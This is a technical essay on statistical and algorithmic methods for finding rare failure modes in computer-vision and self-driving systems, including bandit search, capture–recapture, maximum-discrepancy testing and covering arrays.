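Three thousand unsuccessful tries by paid workers show at most that workers who search in this way succeed on fewer than one try in 1,000. They don't show that the error rate in use is below 0.1%.

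Even a valid upper bound on the error rate doesn't rule out serious failure modes. If white dogs are rare, a system can get every one of them wrong and still have an error rate of 0.02%, well below the 0.1% bound from 3,000 results with no errors.

### How far would a car have to drive?

The same calculation shows how hard it is to prove that a very rare failure is rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles self-driving cars would need to cover to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive

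$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died, since the relative error of a count of $x$ events is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes far fewer miles.

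| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

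Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Ten years later, Waymo's robotaxis have driven almost the distance in the first cell of the table. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, 50 million of them in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion still take 44 years. Waymo carried paying passengers on many of these trips, so it gathered the evidence after release.

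The miles also included a death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Waymo may not have been to blame, but the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used counts deaths regardless of blame. With one death, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

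Waymo's miles aren't a random sample of American driving. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it almost never snows where the cars operate, and that the comparison excludes motorways and doesn't adjust for differences such as the time of day. A good record under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a snowy motorway.

Crashes of all kinds are common enough to compare. An independent study covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where the human rate predicts 203, far too large a gap to be chance. But Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron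 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such overall figures can play down rare situations. (They also describe the whole car. A vision error that causes no crash doesn't appear in them.)

Outsiders cannot calculate even a crash rate for most of Waymo's competitors. These companies must report crashes, but IIHS, the research institute of American car insurers, notes that they publish few or no mileage figures and that no national rule requires them to report mileage.

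### Failure modes that turned up only once

An error rate also doesn't show whether the remaining errors belong to one failure mode or to hundreds. Ecologists have a similar problem when they use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species live in a forest. Their methods rely on the number of species seen only once or twice, because a survey that finds many such species has probably missed others.

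Suppose a team has 200 confirmed reports and has sorted them into failure modes. Sixty of these modes appear in only one report each. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next report will show a new mode:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{60}{200} = 0.30,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of modes seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of reports. To see why, take one of the 200 reports at random and ask whether its mode appears anywhere in the other 199. For 60 of the 200 it doesn't, so those reports would have been new. The margin of error here is about eight percentage points either way.

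The other 70% of reports will repeat known modes, so the duplicate rate $d$ in the earlier cost formula is 0.7. If each confirmed failure costs 1.91 dollars, as in the cheapest case there, the next new mode will cost about 6.40 dollars.

To estimate how many modes are still missing, the team also needs $f_2$, the number seen exactly twice. If $f_2$ is 15, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives

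$$f_0 \geq \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{60^2}{2 \times 15} = 120,$$

where $f_0$ is the number of modes that nobody has reported. The formula would give the number itself if all modes were equally easy to find. They aren't, and the differences can only add to the number missing, because any number of very rare modes could exist without leaving a trace in 200 reports. The bound is itself an estimate, though. With 20 modes seen twice it would be 90, and with 10 it would be 180.

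Suppose the remaining 110 reports concern ten common modes. The team then knows 85 modes and is missing at least 120, so it has found fewer than half of all modes. Yet 70% of new reports will concern modes it already knows. A team that judges its progress by how many reports look familiar will therefore overestimate the share of modes it has found.

Both estimates depend on how the team sorts and checks its reports. If it counts white dogs on grass and white dogs on snow as separate modes, more modes appear only once and both estimates rise. False reports that pass validation also raise the estimates, because they seldom match other reports. If 20 of the 60 single reports are false, removing them lowers the estimated chance of a new mode to 40 in 180, or 22%, and lowers Chao's bound from 120 to 53. Repetition lowers both estimates. If a worker submits five variants of a successful trick,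 a mode that would have appeared once appears five times.

The estimates also describe what the same people would find if they kept searching in the same way, not what users will encounter. To estimate what users will encounter, the team has to sort the errors in a random sample of inputs into failure modes. If the system is wrong on 1% of inputs, collecting 200 errors means checking about 20,000 inputs. If 60 of the modes then appear only once, errors of unknown kinds affect about 60 in 20,000 inputs, or 0.3%, and would remain even if engineers completely fixed every known mode.

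### Comparing what two groups find

Another way to estimate the total number of failure modes is to let two groups search separately and compare their lists. This method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

Suppose one group finds 80 failure modes, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The other group has found 20 of the first group's 80 modes, or a quarter. If it has also found a quarter of all the modes, then its 50 are a quarter of the total:

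$$\hat N = \frac{80 \times 50}{20} = 200.$$

Together the groups have found 110 modes, so about 90 are missing. Because the overlap is only 20 modes, the total could easily be anywhere from 140 to 250, even if all the assumptions hold.

The groups have to test the same version of the system, and someone has to recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same mode. The groups also have to search independently, so that the second group is no more likely to find a mode the first group found than one the first group missed. This is hard to achieve with people because some failures are easier for everyone to think of.

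Suppose there are really 400 modes, of which 80 are conspicuous and 320 are obscure.

| | Conspicuous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes that exist | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Found by the first group | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Found by the second group | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found by both | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Estimate | 80 | 320 | 200 |

Within each kind, the groups search independently and the formula gives the right answer. But both groups find conspicuous modes more often, so their lists overlap more than they would if all modes were equally easy to find. The combined estimate is 200, half the true number.

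Separate estimates for each kind would fix this example, but the team would first have to know which modes are conspicuous. The estimate for the obscure modes also depends on just two shared finds. With one shared find, that estimate would be 640, and with four it would be 160.

No calculation can detect modes that neither group would ever find. If all the searchers use daylight photographs, the system could have another 1,000 failure modes at night and the lists would not change. Using groups with different backgrounds and methods reduces this risk. But if their methods differ so much that one group uses only daylight photographs and the other only night photographs, their lists will share almost no failures and the estimate will be far too high.

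### Why each new failure costs more than the last

A team that knows it is missing 120 failure modes might hire twice as many people to search. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what such an increase achieves in software testing. They used fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of randomly generated inputs to another program to make it crash. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and recorded when each crash occurred and when the fuzzers first reached each part of the code.

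They simulated most of the larger tests instead of running them directly. To represent twice as many machines, they halved the recorded time of every discovery, as if the fuzzer had produced inputs twice as fast. This is optimistic, because it assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead.

Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of discoveries, or fewer. If a hundredfold increase in machines turns up five new bugs, finding the next five takes another hundredfold increase. Adding machines does, however, make it much faster to find the same bugs again. With 512 machines, the time needed to find the known vulnerabilities in one set of programs fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute.

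The cost rises because bugs differ so much in how often a random input triggers them. If input after input has the same probability $p_i$ of triggering bug $i$, the expected number of bugs found after $n$ inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right].$$

The fuzzer will probably find bug $i$ once $n$ reaches about $1/p_i$. Suppose the most frequent bug has a probability of 1 in 100, the next 1 in 200, the next 1 in 400, and so on. The fuzzer then finds about one more bug each time the number of inputs doubles. If finding the first 10 bugs costs 1,000 dollars, finding the first 15 costs 32,000 dollars and finding the first 20 costs about a million.

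Böhme and Falk simulated a similar distribution and got curves much like the measured ones. They present this as an explanation, not a proof. The pattern disappears if only one bug is left or if all bugs are equally likely. In one program, coverage jumped suddenly during a longer run before the slow growth resumed.

The result applies directly to any search that draws random images if failure modes differ in frequency as much as bugs do. They probably do, since some scenes are thousands of times rarer than others, but Böhme and Falk studied only software.

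Böhme and Falk's result carries over less well to people, because they don't keep drawing at random from the same inputs. A worker who notices that the system miscounts overlapping objects changes what she tries next. When asked about the result, security researchers similarly told Böhme and Falk that a better fuzzer can reduce the computing needed by orders of magnitude, so improving the method helps more than adding machines. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* also found evidence that teams looking for software bugs were more effective when they searched broadly before going deep.

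Workers in the study by Li and colleagues found failures faster in later rounds, but each new failure mode may still have taken longer to find than the last. The study counted individual failures, and workers can produce those faster by repeating a trick.

A team can check this in its own records by plotting the number of distinct failure modes found against the hours of search, with each step along the hours axis doubling the hours. A straight line means that each new mode takes a constant multiple of the hours the last one took. If the line bends upwards after new people join or someone tries a different kind of scene, the team has more to gain from variety than from more hours of the same search.

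## Can an algorithm tell people where to look?

Searchers repeat what has worked before, and inspectors who check random images spend most of their time on correct answers. A team can reduce both problems by letting an algorithm pick the images for people to judge. This requires a pool of unlabelled images, such as all the images users sent to the system last month. The team can easily run the system on the whole pool, but is limited by how many images people can check.

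### Betting on groups of images

Lakkaraju and colleagues search for unknown unknowns one label at a time. For the label "cat", they keep only the images that the system labels "cat" with confidence above the threshold, so every error in this pool is an unknown unknown.

Their algorithm first divides the pool into groups. It records which small patches of similar pixels each image contains, then looks for short descriptions such as "has this patch but lacks that one". A good description covers images that look alike, differ from the rest and received similar confidence scores. The algorithm keeps adding descriptions until every image belongs to a group.

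It then treats the groups as a *multi-armed bandit*, a term that comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to split her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and those she has hardly tried. Here each group is a machine, each coin is a question to a person, and a win is finding an unknown unknown.

After checking one image from each group, the algorithm always picks the group with the highest score:

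$$\text{score}_i = \bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the share of checked images in group $i$ that were failures, $n_i$ is the number checked in that group, and $n$ is the number checked overall. Suppose people have checked 50 images. Group A had 8 failures in 20 images and group B had 1 in 5. A scores $0.40 + 0.63 = 1.03$ and B scores $0.20 + 1.25 = 1.45$, so the next image comes from B, because five images say little about it. (This version is simplified. The full one subtracts the cost of each question and gives old results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked images.)

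Telling people where to look can greatly reduce the number of images they must inspect to find each error. Suppose a pool of 10,000 confident answers contains 100 errors, and 80 of them are in one group of 200 images. People would inspect an average of 100 images per error if they chose at random from the whole pool, but only 2.5 if they chose from that group.

This works only if the failures cluster in some groups and the algorithm's features separate those groups from the rest. Otherwise no method of this kind can beat random inspection.

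Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on the cat-and-dog example, with 25,000 photographs. They built the colour bias into the training images, then searched among the classifier's confident "cat" answers. One group contained white chihuahuas, another white cats, and a third brown dogs. The algorithm sampled the white cats less often than either group of dogs, and it sampled every chihuahua. It found more errors than inspecting images at random, checking the least confident answers, or checking the images least like the training data.

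The test was favourable to the algorithm, though, because the experimenters had planted a failure mode that depends on colour, which the patches capture well, and the classifier used the same patches as its input. A failure that depends on viewpoint might be spread over all the groups. People also checked 20% of the pool, which would be impractical for a service with a million confident answers.

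### Paying less for the second white dog

A bandit that has found white chihuahuas keeps returning them until they run out. That lowers the cost per failure but raises $d$, the share of duplicates in the earlier cost formula. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) showed this on cat and dog photographs. Most of the first five failures a bandit returned were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage.

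They propose to value a set of failures by how much of the pool it explains. If $S$ is the set of failures found so far and $c_x$ is the system's confidence on image $x$, the value is

$$U(S) = \sum_{x} c_x \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(x, s),$$

where sim is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they differ more. Only the most similar known failure counts for each image. Suppose the system is 90% confident on an image whose similarity to a known failure is already 0.80. A new failure with similarity 0.85 adds $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$. If the closest known failure had a similarity of only 0.10, the same discovery would add 0.675, fifteen times as much.

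A failure therefore never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. This property, called diminishing returns or submodularity, is what makes a simple greedy search work. Finding the best set of $B$ failures is intractable even for someone who knows where all the failures are. But suppose she just keeps adding whichever failure raises the value most. At any point, adding all $B$ members of the best set would close the gap to the best value. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them closes at least $1/B$ of the gap on its own. After $B$ steps, the remaining gap is at most

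$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^B < \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

of the best value, so the greedy search reaches at least 63% of it.

In a real search, no one knows in advance which images are failures, so Bansal and Weld multiply the value each image would add by the estimated chance that it is a failure. The estimate starts from the system's confidence and changes as people check images from the same group. The 63% guarantee no longer holds with this method, because any check may find nothing.

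On average over four collections, the method achieved 60.9% of the value that a greedy search with full knowledge achieved. It reached between 59% and 74% on the three text collections and 48% on the only image collection. These percentages could be lower if measured against the best possible set, which the greedy search may not find.

The method also scored 46% higher than the bandit on the images, but on a measure the bandit wasn't designed for. On this measure, the bandit did worse than checking the least confident answers. A more serious weakness is that Bansal and Weld computed similarity from raw pixels. Two photographs of the same cat from different angles can have very different pixels, so a set that covers the pool well by pixel similarity may still contain many examples of one failure mode.

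### Giving people a rule to break

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) give workers the hint that workers in *Beat the Machine* lacked. The method is from *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*.

The algorithm learns short rules that approximate the system's confident answers. For a classifier of film reviews, one rule might be that a review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad". A bandit algorithm chooses a rule, and a worker sees a review that fits it. If the review is actually negative, she has found a failure and reports it. Otherwise she rewrites it to be negative but still fit the rule, for example as "the best part was the end credits". If she can't, she rejects the task. The system then classifies the new review, and if it confidently answers "positive", she has produced an unknown unknown.

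Vandenhof and Law tried this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. After the cost of the workers' actions was subtracted, the method scored 32% to 69% higher than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Both the failures already in the pool and those that workers wrote contributed substantially. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with a bandit. Showing workers a rule helped a great deal on every collection except the film reviews, where the rules described the classifier poorly, with a precision of 61%.

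All three collections are text, and images pose two difficulties. A rule about pixels means nothing to a worker, so the rules need features that people can name, such as "has whiskers". She also can't change a photograph as easily as a sentence. (Models that generate images now make this easier.)

### Comparing what people and the system see

Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, avoid the second difficulty by leaving the photographs unchanged and asking people to describe them. They trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then also gave it photographs of aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. It labelled one aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

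For each photograph, the algorithm makes two lists of the most similar photographs, one based on the classifier's features and one based on the nouns in five people's captions. If the lists differ a lot, the classifier probably sees the photograph differently from people. The algorithm adds the 100 most suspicious photographs to the training data, retrains the classifier and repeats the process. Accuracy rose from 46% to 82% in ten rounds. The method also found more unknown unknowns than the bandit or the coverage search, although the coverage search picked better training images when selecting 500 or fewer.

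The captioning work is hard to justify outside an experiment. The photographs came from COCO, which already has captions. A team without captions would have to write 5,000 of them for 1,000 photographs, which would take about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. One person could find nearly all the classifier's errors in under two hours by comparing its labels with the same 1,000 photographs.

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) instead have people examine a few representative photographs to find out why the system failed on them. In their example, a classifier labels a kitchen "conference room". Workers mark the objects that identify a kitchen, such as the oven and the sink. They also name the objects in the parts of the picture that most influenced the classifier, in this case a chair and the ceiling. Comparing the two sets of objects suggests that the classifier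 mislabels kitchens when it overlooks their ovens. The algorithm then flags other confident answers in the same group of images.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report that this improved detection by 31% over earlier methods and found two to three unknown unknowns for every photograph people annotated. The explanation is still an untested hypothesis, like the causes the CATS4ML raters chose. Workers also have to correct the list of objects that software gives them, because the software classifies only 33% of objects correctly.

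### Letting systems disagree

If one system labels a photograph "broccoli" and another labels it "soccer ball", at least one of them is wrong unless the photograph shows both. A team can therefore find likely failures by comparing two systems' answers before anyone looks at the photographs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this a maximum discrepancy competition in *I Am Going MAD*. They ran 11 ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 photographs from Flickr. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they chose the 30 photographs on which the two labels were furthest apart. They measured the distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so two breeds of dog are close together and a chihuahua is far from a watermelon. Both classifiers had to be at least 80% confident, so any error is an unknown unknown at that threshold.

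Five graduate students then judged whether each of the 1,650 photographs showed what the first classifier named, and whether it showed what the second named.

| Result | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| One classifier right, one wrong | 53.5% |
| Both right, because the photograph shows both things | 32.9% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% |

Two thirds of the selected photographs caused at least one classifier to fail. Finding them took about 15 yes-or-no answers per failing photograph, and a pool of a billion would require checking the same number of photographs.

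The method is less efficient for finding the failures of one very good system. Suppose the target system is wrong on 1% of images, the other system is wrong on 10%, and their errors are unrelated and never identical. Then the target system is wrong in only about 9% of their disagreements, though this is still nine times the rate that random inspection would find.

Disagreement between systems can't reveal the errors they share. If both systems label a white dog "cat", nobody will check the photograph. Wang and colleagues found that two of their classifiers, which score almost the same on ImageNet, gave the same wrong label to 3,149 of 7,500 photographs in a collection of hard images. A search based on disagreement would have skipped those photographs, which make up 42% of the collection.

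Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, applied the idea to systems that label every pixel. Choosing images well matters even more here, because outlining an object can take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. From more than 100,000 photographs, they selected 833 on which ten systems disagreed. At first, the method kept selecting similar scenes, with dining tables or potted plants that filled the frame. They then selected images separately for each kind of object and excluded unusually large or small objects.

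Each system's score was the overlap between the area it labelled and the correct area, divided by the total area the two cover. On the standard test, all ten systems averaged above 0.6. On the selected photographs, about 85% of the scores were below 0.6. Often both systems in a pair scored badly, and the other eight usually did too. Disagreement between systems can therefore help find images that are hard for all of them, as long as the systems fail in different ways.

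### Keeping only the failures

The collection of 7,500 hard images is ImageNet-A. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by discarding every image that a classifier got right. Users of Flickr and the nature website iNaturalist had already tagged the photographs, so the team could compare the classifier's answers with the tags automatically.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the steps for dragonflies. They downloaded 81,413 photographs and ran two versions of a common classifier, ResNet-50, on ten different crops of each. If either version recognised the dragonfly in any crop, or gave "dragonfly" a confidence above 15%, they removed the photograph. That left 8,925. They then kept at most 15 photographs with the same misclassification, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand. Doing this for all 200 labels took graduate students several months.

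The photographs were also hard for classifiers that had played no part in selecting them. One of these, DenseNet-121, got about 2% right, compared with roughly 90% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. People got an estimated 90% of the hard photographs right. Once the algorithm had removed the easy images, the team also noticed patterns in the errors. Classifiers mistook hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds, and snow led them to answer "shovel".

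The 2% accuracy applies only to one generation of classifiers. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP, which learned from images and captions, got about 77% of ImageNet-A right. Also, not every photograph in the collection is an unknown unknown, because the filter required low confidence in the right label but not high confidence in a wrong one.

### From failures to a description

People can spot patterns like the hummingbird feeders only if they look through thousands of failures. *Domino* (2022) automates part of this search. It needs labelled images to identify the system's wrong answers. A network like CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. The algorithm then looks for groups of images that have similar lists and on which the system makes similar errors. Because the network converts text in the same way, the algorithm can also find the phrase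 that best matches each group, such as "a photo of a white dog".

To test it, the researchers planted weaknesses in classifiers, so they knew which groups the algorithm should find. It recovered only 36% of 1,235 such groups, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. *Domino* did not establish whether the descriptions help anyone.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They showed 15 people 40 groups of images found by two such algorithms and asked them to guess where an object detector fails. The groups helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but people still had trouble forming hypotheses. This may be because a group of failures can fit several explanations, which also made Deblinder's reports hard to interpret. If all the failures in a group show dogs on sofas, the detector may fail on dogs on sofas, on dogs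 indoors, or only on those few pictures.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaVision, a tool that lets the user test each guess immediately. The user types a description, such as "a dog on a sofa", and the tool uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from five billion web images. She marks a few of the vision system's answers as right or wrong, and the next batch contains more pictures like the failures. When a topic stops yielding anything new, a language model suggests others. Groups that users found this way had failure rates two to three times as high as those from automatic grouping. The user decides what counts as an error and can drop any group that makes no sense to her.

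A more recent method, *LADDER* (Ghosh et al., 2025), has a language model do the guessing. The model is given text that matches the images a classifier gets wrong, and it proposes what those images have in common.

Researchers developed most of these methods for systems with a fixed list of labels, and two of the steps work less well with vision-language models. Keeping only the confident answers excludes few images when a model is as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was on WorldVQA. Comparing labels is less reliable because two different answers, such as "dog" and "Bichon Frise", can both be right.

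### Scenes that the pool lacks

An algorithm that chooses from a pool can't find a failure on a scene that the pool doesn't contain. Suppose a scene appears in one in a million photographs. There would be about a 15% chance that Wang and colleagues' 168,000 Flickr photographs included it at all. A random collection of five billion would contain about 5,000 examples, which is a good reason to use the largest pool available.

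A larger image pool doesn't help with scenes that nobody photographs or uploads, and even LAION-400M lacks most noun-adjective pairs. AdaVision can also miss scenes that are in the pool, because it relies on CLIP to find them. When a user asks for a dog seen from below, AdaVision won't retrieve one if CLIP can't distinguish such pictures from others.

The most realistic images to search are those a deployed system has already processed, but any mistakes found there have already been made. That is acceptable for a photo service, but the maker of a self-driving car needs to test how the system responds to a child lying in the road before any camera has recorded such a scene.

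## How few tests cover the combinations of scene factors?

A carmaker can plan a test scene, such as a child lying in the road, instead of waiting for a camera to record one. Its testers list the factors of a scene and the values each factor can take, then compose scenes from the list. Ten factors with five values each make nearly ten million possible scenes, but fewer than 200 scenes can cover every combination of values of any three factors. Whether these scenes find most failures depends on how good the list is and how many factors it usually takes to cause a failure.

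### Writing down what can vary

Testers usually start from the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues did this at the engineering company Bosch for a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. They listed ten factors. Seven describe the surroundings, such as time of day, road condition and rain. The other three describe whether the person is an adult or a child, whether they are walking, jogging or cycling, and whether their contrast with the background is high or low. These factors allow 11,520 combinations. The rule that a wet or icy road always reflects light removes 2,304 of them.

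A list like this contains only what its authors thought of. Chemical engineers have had the same problem since the 1970s, and one of their answers is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes each parameter of a plant, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with *guide words* such as "no", "more" and "reverse". The team then asks, for example, what could cause "reverse flow" and what would happen next.

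Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed light from its source, through the air and off objects, into the camera, where optics and electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. Information can be lost at any stage. They divided the process into seven stages with 52 parameters in total, then paired each of 17 guide words with each parameter, which gave 884 combinations to consider.

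| Stage and parameter | Guide word | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | The system confuses identical objects in a regular pattern |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | The system takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | Details disappear in the dark |

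According to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on the list for a year and produced 947 entries. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports that the list had more than 1,000 entries by 2023.

To find out whether the entries describe real difficulties, the team ran six algorithms that use a pair of cameras to estimate distance on three public image sets. In the parts of the images that experts had outlined as containing a hazard, the algorithms' error rates were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high as in the images as a whole. The evidence is weakest for the street scenes. Shiny, transparent and very dark surfaces also disrupted the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances, so those distances were scarcest on the surfaces the team most needed to test.

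In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) then reduced the list to 117 hazards for paired cameras and looked for each of them in well-known public image sets. They found usable examples of 48. Another 50, including a cracked lens, a cloud of pollen and a rainbow in mist, appeared in none of the sets, so running an algorithm on every image would not test how it handles them.

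*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that the method's success depends greatly on the analyst and on how the team works together, and that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. Zendel's team found that different analysts interpreted the same general entry in quite different ways, so the 2017 list states what must be visible in the image.

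### A covering array with four tests

Testing from a checklist of hazards yields one picture with glare and another with fog. A system may handle each one and still fail when glare and fog occur together.

A *covering array* of strength $t$ is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any $t$ factors appears at least once. Suppose a tester has three factors with two values each: light (day or dusk), direction (a cyclist seen from the front or from behind), and visibility (in full view or partly hidden). These give eight possible scenes. Light and direction have four combinations, so covering all pairs takes at least four tests. She lists those four combinations, then chooses a visibility value for each.

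| Test | Light | Direction | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Front | Full view |
| 2 | Day | Behind | Partly hidden |
| 3 | Dusk | Front | Partly hidden |
| 4 | Dusk | Behind | Full view |

Once she chooses "full view" for test 1, the other three tests are determined. Test 2 must have "partly hidden", because "day" has to appear with both "full view" and "partly hidden". Test 3 must also have "partly hidden", because "front" has to appear with both too. Test 4 needs "full view", or "dusk" would never appear with it. The four tests now contain all twelve pairs of values.

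The detector in an earlier example always misses a cyclist who is seen from behind, at dusk and partly hidden, and the array that covers pairs doesn't contain that scene. The failure has an interaction order of three, so such an array can miss it. An array of strength three would need all eight scenes.

### From three factors to ten

Ten factors form 45 pairs. If each factor has five values, each pair of factors has 25 combinations of values, so there are $45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$ pairs of values to cover. The ten factors also form 120 sets of three, each with 125 combinations, which makes 15,000 triples of values. Each test scene covers 45 pairs and 120 triples, so covering all the pairs takes at least $1{,}125/45 = 25$ tests, and covering all the triples takes at least $15{,}000/120 = 125$.

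For up to six factors with five values, arrays with exactly 25 and 125 tests exist. A tester can extend the larger one to twelve factors by doubling it:

1. She gives each of the six factors a copy, and in all 125 tests the copy takes the same value as the original. The only triples still missing are those in which a factor and its own copy have different values.
2. She numbers the values 0 to 4 and takes the 25-test array for pairs. In these tests each copy takes the original's value plus one, starting again at 0 after 4.
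3. She repeats the second step with plus two, plus three and plus four.

This gives $125 + 4 \times 25 = 225$ tests for twelve factors, and if she has only ten, she can ignore the other two. The smallest published arrays for ten factors with five values each have 185 tests for triples and fewer than 40 for pairs.

At one minute per scene, 185 tests take about three hours. The same number of random scenes would leave about 3,400 of the 15,000 triples untried.

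Adding factors makes an array grow only slowly. To see why, take $k$ factors with $v$ values each and fill in $N$ tests at random. The expected number of missing combinations of $t$ values is

$$\binom{k}{t}\, v^t \left(1 - v^{-t}\right)^N.$$

If this is below 1, at least one way of filling in the tests must cover every combination. For triples of five-valued factors, this gives a bound of 1,198 tests with ten factors and 2,095 with a hundred. The best arrays are far smaller, but the bound shows how slowly the size grows with the number of factors. Ten times as many factors less than doubles the bound, because the size grows with the logarithm of $k$.

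Raising $t$ increases the number of tests much more. An array for five-valued factors needs at least $5^t$ tests, so each additional factor in the combinations multiplies the minimum by five. Gladisch and colleagues used a tool called PICT to build arrays for their crossing scene, in which most factors have only two or three values.

| Combinations of | Tests |
|---|---|
| 2 factors | 21 |
| 3 factors | 73 |
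| 4 factors | 210 |
| 5 factors | 544 |
| 6 factors | 1,224 |
| 8 factors | 4,393 |

The 21 tests for pairs are only one more than the minimum, but the 4,393 tests for sets of eight are almost half of the 9,216 possible scenes.

Testers can also use an array to fill the gaps in a set of images they already have. Eight scenes that the Bosch team had simulated earlier covered 175 of the 321 possible pairs, and PICT needed 15 more tests to cover the rest. When the team drew scenes at random instead, 21 scenes missed about 28 pairs, 50 missed about three, and 100 sometimes still missed one or two. This comparison doesn't measure how many failures each method finds.

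Only so many factors can sensibly go into one array. If a tester treats each of the 117 hazards for paired cameras as a factor with the values "present" and "absent", ten tests can cover all pairs. But the average picture would contain dozens of hazards, perhaps including a cracked lens, a rainbow and a cloud of pollen. If a system failed on it, the tester would have little idea why, and people might not be able to interpret the picture either.

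### Do failures really need only a few factors?

An array for pairs or triples is worth using only if most failures have a low interaction order. The best-known evidence comes from Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo, who in 2004 compared fault records from several kinds of software and worked out how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each fault.

| Share of faults triggered by | Medical devices | NASA database | Web browser | Web server |
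|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 condition | 66% | 68% | 29% | 42% |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 93% | 76% | 70% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% |

No recorded fault needed more than six conditions to trigger it. The records probably make high-order faults look rarer than they are, because they include only faults that somebody has triggered. Users trigger a fault that needs two conditions far more often than one that needs six, so they will report many more two-condition faults even if programmers make both kinds of mistake equally often.

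Programs also differ from neural networks in how factors combine to cause a failure. A programmer writes explicit conditions, such as "if the account is closed and the payment is pending", and seldom combines six of them. A network adds up thousands of small influences, so a failure can result from many slightly unfavourable values, none of which is essential.

Failures of this kind have a high interaction order, yet they can be easy to find. Suppose each of ten factors has one unfavourable value out of five, and a detector fails whenever at least four factors are unfavourable. No combination of three values is enough to cause the failure, so an array for triples isn't guaranteed to include a failing scene. But 12% of all scenes fail, and 185 varied tests will almost certainly include some of them. An array for triples is likely to miss a failure that needs one specific combination of four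 or more values, which occurs in at most one scene in 625.

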